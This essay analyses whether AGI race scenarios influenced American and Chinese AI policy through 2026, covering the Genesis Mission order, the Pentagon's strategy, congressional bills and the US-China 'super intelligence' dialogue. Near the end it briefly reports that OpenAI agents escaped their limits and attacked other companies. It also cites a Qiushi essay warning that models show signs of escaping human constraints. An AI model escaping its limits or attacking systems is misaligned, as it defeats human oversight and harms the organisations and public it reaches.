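The order creates a computing platform for scientists. It requires the secretary of energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and automated laboratories. Researchers would use the platform to train models for particular sciences and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of the research. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

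The order provides no money, so the work depends on what Congress has appropriated. The commission, by contrast, had asked Congress to fund its AGI program. Like the Action Plan, the order never mentions AGI, superintelligence or loss of control.

The Department of Energy (2025) said the mission would double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which is growth of about 7% a year. In *AI 2027*, AI makes American AI research 25 times faster by August 2027. AI research might speed up more than other fields, but a doubling in ten years would still be a very modest goal for an official who expected anything like the scenario.

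Genesis could still contribute to AGI, since its agents and computers might be useful for AI research. A stated goal of the order is a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", and a later president could redirect the program. But the order as written creates a program for using AI in science, and its comparison to the Manhattan Project is about the size of the effort, not about a weapon that only one country can have.

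### The Pentagon

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI Acceleration Strategy for the military. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, the strategy says that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly.

This reasoning is typical of a race, since it accepts less caution in return for speed. But the strategy applies it to getting AI into military use rather than to building AGI. The risks differ too, since a badly tested targeting system could kill people, while a rushed superintelligence might escape everyone's control. The Cipher Brief also reports that the budget didn't match the rhetoric.

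The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI developers, over the company's refusal to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. The dispute doesn't settle how officials saw AGI, because a government determined to reach it before China would have had good reason to keep working with Anthropic, but also reason to want a developer that obeyed it.

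### Congress

The AI provisions in the defense authorization act that Congress passed in December 2025 mostly concern ordinary AI. The act bans the Defense Department and intelligence agencies from using the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, and it orders a department-wide system for assessing and buying AI.

The act mentions AGI in one place, where it requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee's work includes planning for systems that approach or achieve AGI and assessing how adversaries are pursuing them. This is closer to the scenarios' subject than anything in the Action Plan or the Genesis order, but the act creates a committee to study AGI, not a program to build it. The act doesn't cite a scenario as the reason, though statutes seldom cite the sources of their ideas.

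The Cipher Brief describes two bipartisan bills about competition with China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would have Congress review sales of advanced chips to adversaries, and the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would address Chinese efforts to train models on the outputs of American ones.

By December 2026 Congress also had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer, but none had become law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would go further and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

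*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that in Congress in January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of Yudkowsky and Soares's book about AI takeover. This shows that the book had a lawmaker's attention, but it doesn't connect the book to a particular bill.

### When AI became "super intelligence"

Searching American documents for the word "superintelligence" no longer works as a test after September 2026. Trump told the United Nations on September 22 that he wanted all US documents to call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Walker (2026) notes in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that it was unclear whether he meant the word in its existing sense.

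In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) reports that an executive order told agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", though some still used the old term in December. The White House has also launched a "super intelligence" competition for children. An agency that includes "superintelligence" in its plans may therefore only be buying ordinary AI, such as a chatbot.

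Trump's UN speech firmly supported racing. He said the government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", rejected any global scheme to control it, and compared predictions of doom to a hoax. But he also said "we have to be careful", and in December he said AI "might be too super". He proposed no policy with either comment. By the end of the week of the speech, his government had agreed to discuss AI's risks with China.

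### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have found some common ground on AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol meant to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. Both governments can share that goal while still racing each other.

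The visit took place amid White House accusations, made in a memo, that Chinese entities were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026).

Bessent said China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, and doubted that the discussions would be the same if China had the lead. Chinese commentators said nearly the opposite about the next summit, according to Asia Times. They thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. Bessent's view partly resembles Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate from a position of strength, but Aschenbrenner wanted a deal in which China gave up superintelligence, which nobody in these talks had proposed.

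When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calling it an "AI Dialogue". The White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), though China's text suggests they had not.

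The agreement covers AI in general, but someone who saw only the American version of its name could think the two powers had opened negotiations about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Berkowitz adds that it wasn't clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each country would have to tell the other.

The channel is still close to what participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted, which was a way to reach China that existed before the crisis. It could help if AI agents attacked both countries and each suspected the other, but it would not slow the development of more capable systems.

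Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *Trump on superintelligence* (Thibodeau, 2026) collects what each side said afterwards. Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" but didn't describe them. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China published only a short record of the meeting. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", and Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

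If Bessent was right, the November agreement went beyond the 2024 one, because it covered military decisions in general and not only nuclear weapons. But only one of the governments has described the commitment and neither has written it down, so it is hard to check or enforce. If the race is a trust dilemma, a channel that both countries used would probably help more.

On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed something broader, calling for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, which is essentially an intelligence explosion. His office promised that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The compact would address loss of control more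 directly than the US-China dialogue does, but in December 2026 it was only a proposal.

### What China wants

The best public evidence still suggests that the Chinese government is competing for leadership in AI generally, not running a crash program for AGI. In their March 2026 threat assessment, US intelligence agencies called China the most capable competitor in AI and said it aimed to overtake the United States as world leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. That aim covers the whole field and fits the policy of spreading AI through the economy, which Luong described to the US-China commission and Chan described to Congress.

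China's response to American chips supports this. The Cipher Brief reports that the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but that none had arrived because Beijing was steering its technology companies towards domestic chipmakers. A government rushing to build the first superintelligence, with much less computing power than its rival, would presumably have taken the chips. China might instead have wanted a supply that Washington couldn't cut off, which would make sense for a longer race. If American officials believed that a few months' lead would decide everything, it is just as hard to explain why they offered to sell their rival what it most lacked.

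Chinese companies also act for commercial reasons. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, points out that Zhipu AI earns more than 60% of its revenue from services for businesses, and that Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' priorities to constraints on the industry and Beijing's policies.

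The companies' ambitions may be changing. Thibodeau reports that Chinese AI leaders now talk openly about systems that improve themselves, and that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that the companies now take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. A company that built a self-improving system could start an intelligence explosion even if its government had not planned one.

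New evidence also suggests Chinese concern about losing control of AI. On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It said AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and even threaten human survival. According to Thibodeau, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

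Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website ran a much shorter version of the essay that kept the warning, so the editors evidently thought it mattered. But the warning is only one sentence, and the essay doesn't call for slowing AI down. Thibodeau adds that the Chinese phrase can also have the looser meaning "intelligence burst", and that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

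Much of the essay welcomes AI as a source of economic growth, complains that a few rich countries have most of the models and investment, and blames unilateral export controls for damaging trust between major powers. The warning that AI's dangers cross borders also suits China's diplomacy, because it makes American restrictions look like an obstacle to dealing with them. China could sincerely believe the warning and still find it useful in negotiations.

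Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the organization AI Safety Connect, told the Chinese outlet The Paper (2026) that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 also names loss of control as a risk. China released the framework in September, two months before the *Qiushi* essay, while continuing to promote AI throughout its economy. Miailhe wants the United States and China to start by agreeing on red lines for loss of control and malicious use.

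### Can a government race without saying so?

*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that the United States is already "chasing artificial 'superintelligence' (ASI) in pursuit of permanent dominance". This doesn't match the government's stated aims in the Action Plan and the Genesis order. It better describes some American companies, which say they are trying to build superintelligence and, according to the article, rely on private investment.

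But a government can bring AGI closer without its own AGI program if companies are doing the work. It does so when it speeds up permits for their data centers and removes rules that might slow them down, even if no official has thought about AGI. The effect on safety could be much the same as that of a deliberate race.

The motive still matters for judging the scenarios, because an administration that wanted cheap electricity, exports and fewer regulations would have written much of the Action Plan even if it had never heard of a decisive strategic advantage.

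### Other causes

American technology companies have committed more than $500 billion a year to AI from 2025 to 2027, according to the same article. That alone gives a government reason to care about data centers and exports. Competition with China also developed independently of the scenarios. Chip controls began in 2022, and DeepSeek's success in January 2025 focused Congress's worries on a specific company.

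Domestic politics may explain some of what the US government did on AI in 2026. Walker reports that Trump renamed AI amid protests over data centers and concern about jobs, and that his advisers warned that public distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections.

The behavior of AI systems may better explain the turn towards restraint. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that by March Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack as well as a national government, and that in April the company started a project to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. They say agents at OpenAI began escaping their limits in May and were attacking other companies in July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and a fuller, more alarming one emerged in August. Yudkowsky and colleagues want an international ban on superintelligence, so they had reason to pick frightening events, but officials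 had seen the same news.

OpenAI's public account of its agents' attacks came too late to have started the talks, though it may have made an agreement easier to reach in September. Bessent had already announced the protocol on powerful models in May, and according to Asia Times, Reuters had already reported plans for an AI dialogue on July 21. Mythos came early enough to have influenced the May protocol, and worry about hackers getting such a model would explain the protocol's focus on non-state actors. The *Qiushi* essay also cites events, including automated AI attacks on water and power systems in several cities during 2026, and it introduces its warning about human survival without citing a scenario.

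### What the order of events can show

*AI 2027* appeared after Trump had ordered the Action Plan, so it can't have prompted that order. *Situational Awareness* came out before every step in the table, so it could have influenced any of them. But many other things also happened before those steps, so the timing is only weak evidence that it did.

The US-China talks in 2026 are weak evidence that the scenarios influenced governments, because the cyber incidents and other pressures would probably have led to talks anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the scenarios had a real influence. If talks were 90% likely with that influence and 80% likely without it, learning that they took place should raise the estimate only to about 53%.

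An openly declared American crash program for AGI would have been more informative. If the chance of one was 10% with influence from the scenarios and 2% without, seeing one would raise the estimated probability of influence from 50% to about 83%. Not seeing one lowers it only to about 48%, since such a program was unlikely in either case. The absence of a program is therefore poor evidence that the scenarios influenced nobody in government, though it is good evidence that governments hadn't adopted the commission's policy.

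Unpublished records could provide stronger evidence than many public documents whose dates only suggest influence. Such records might include minutes of a meeting in which an official cited *AI 2027* before changing a recommendation, or drafts of the Action Plan in which officials added or removed passages about AGI. Some of these records may not become public for decades.
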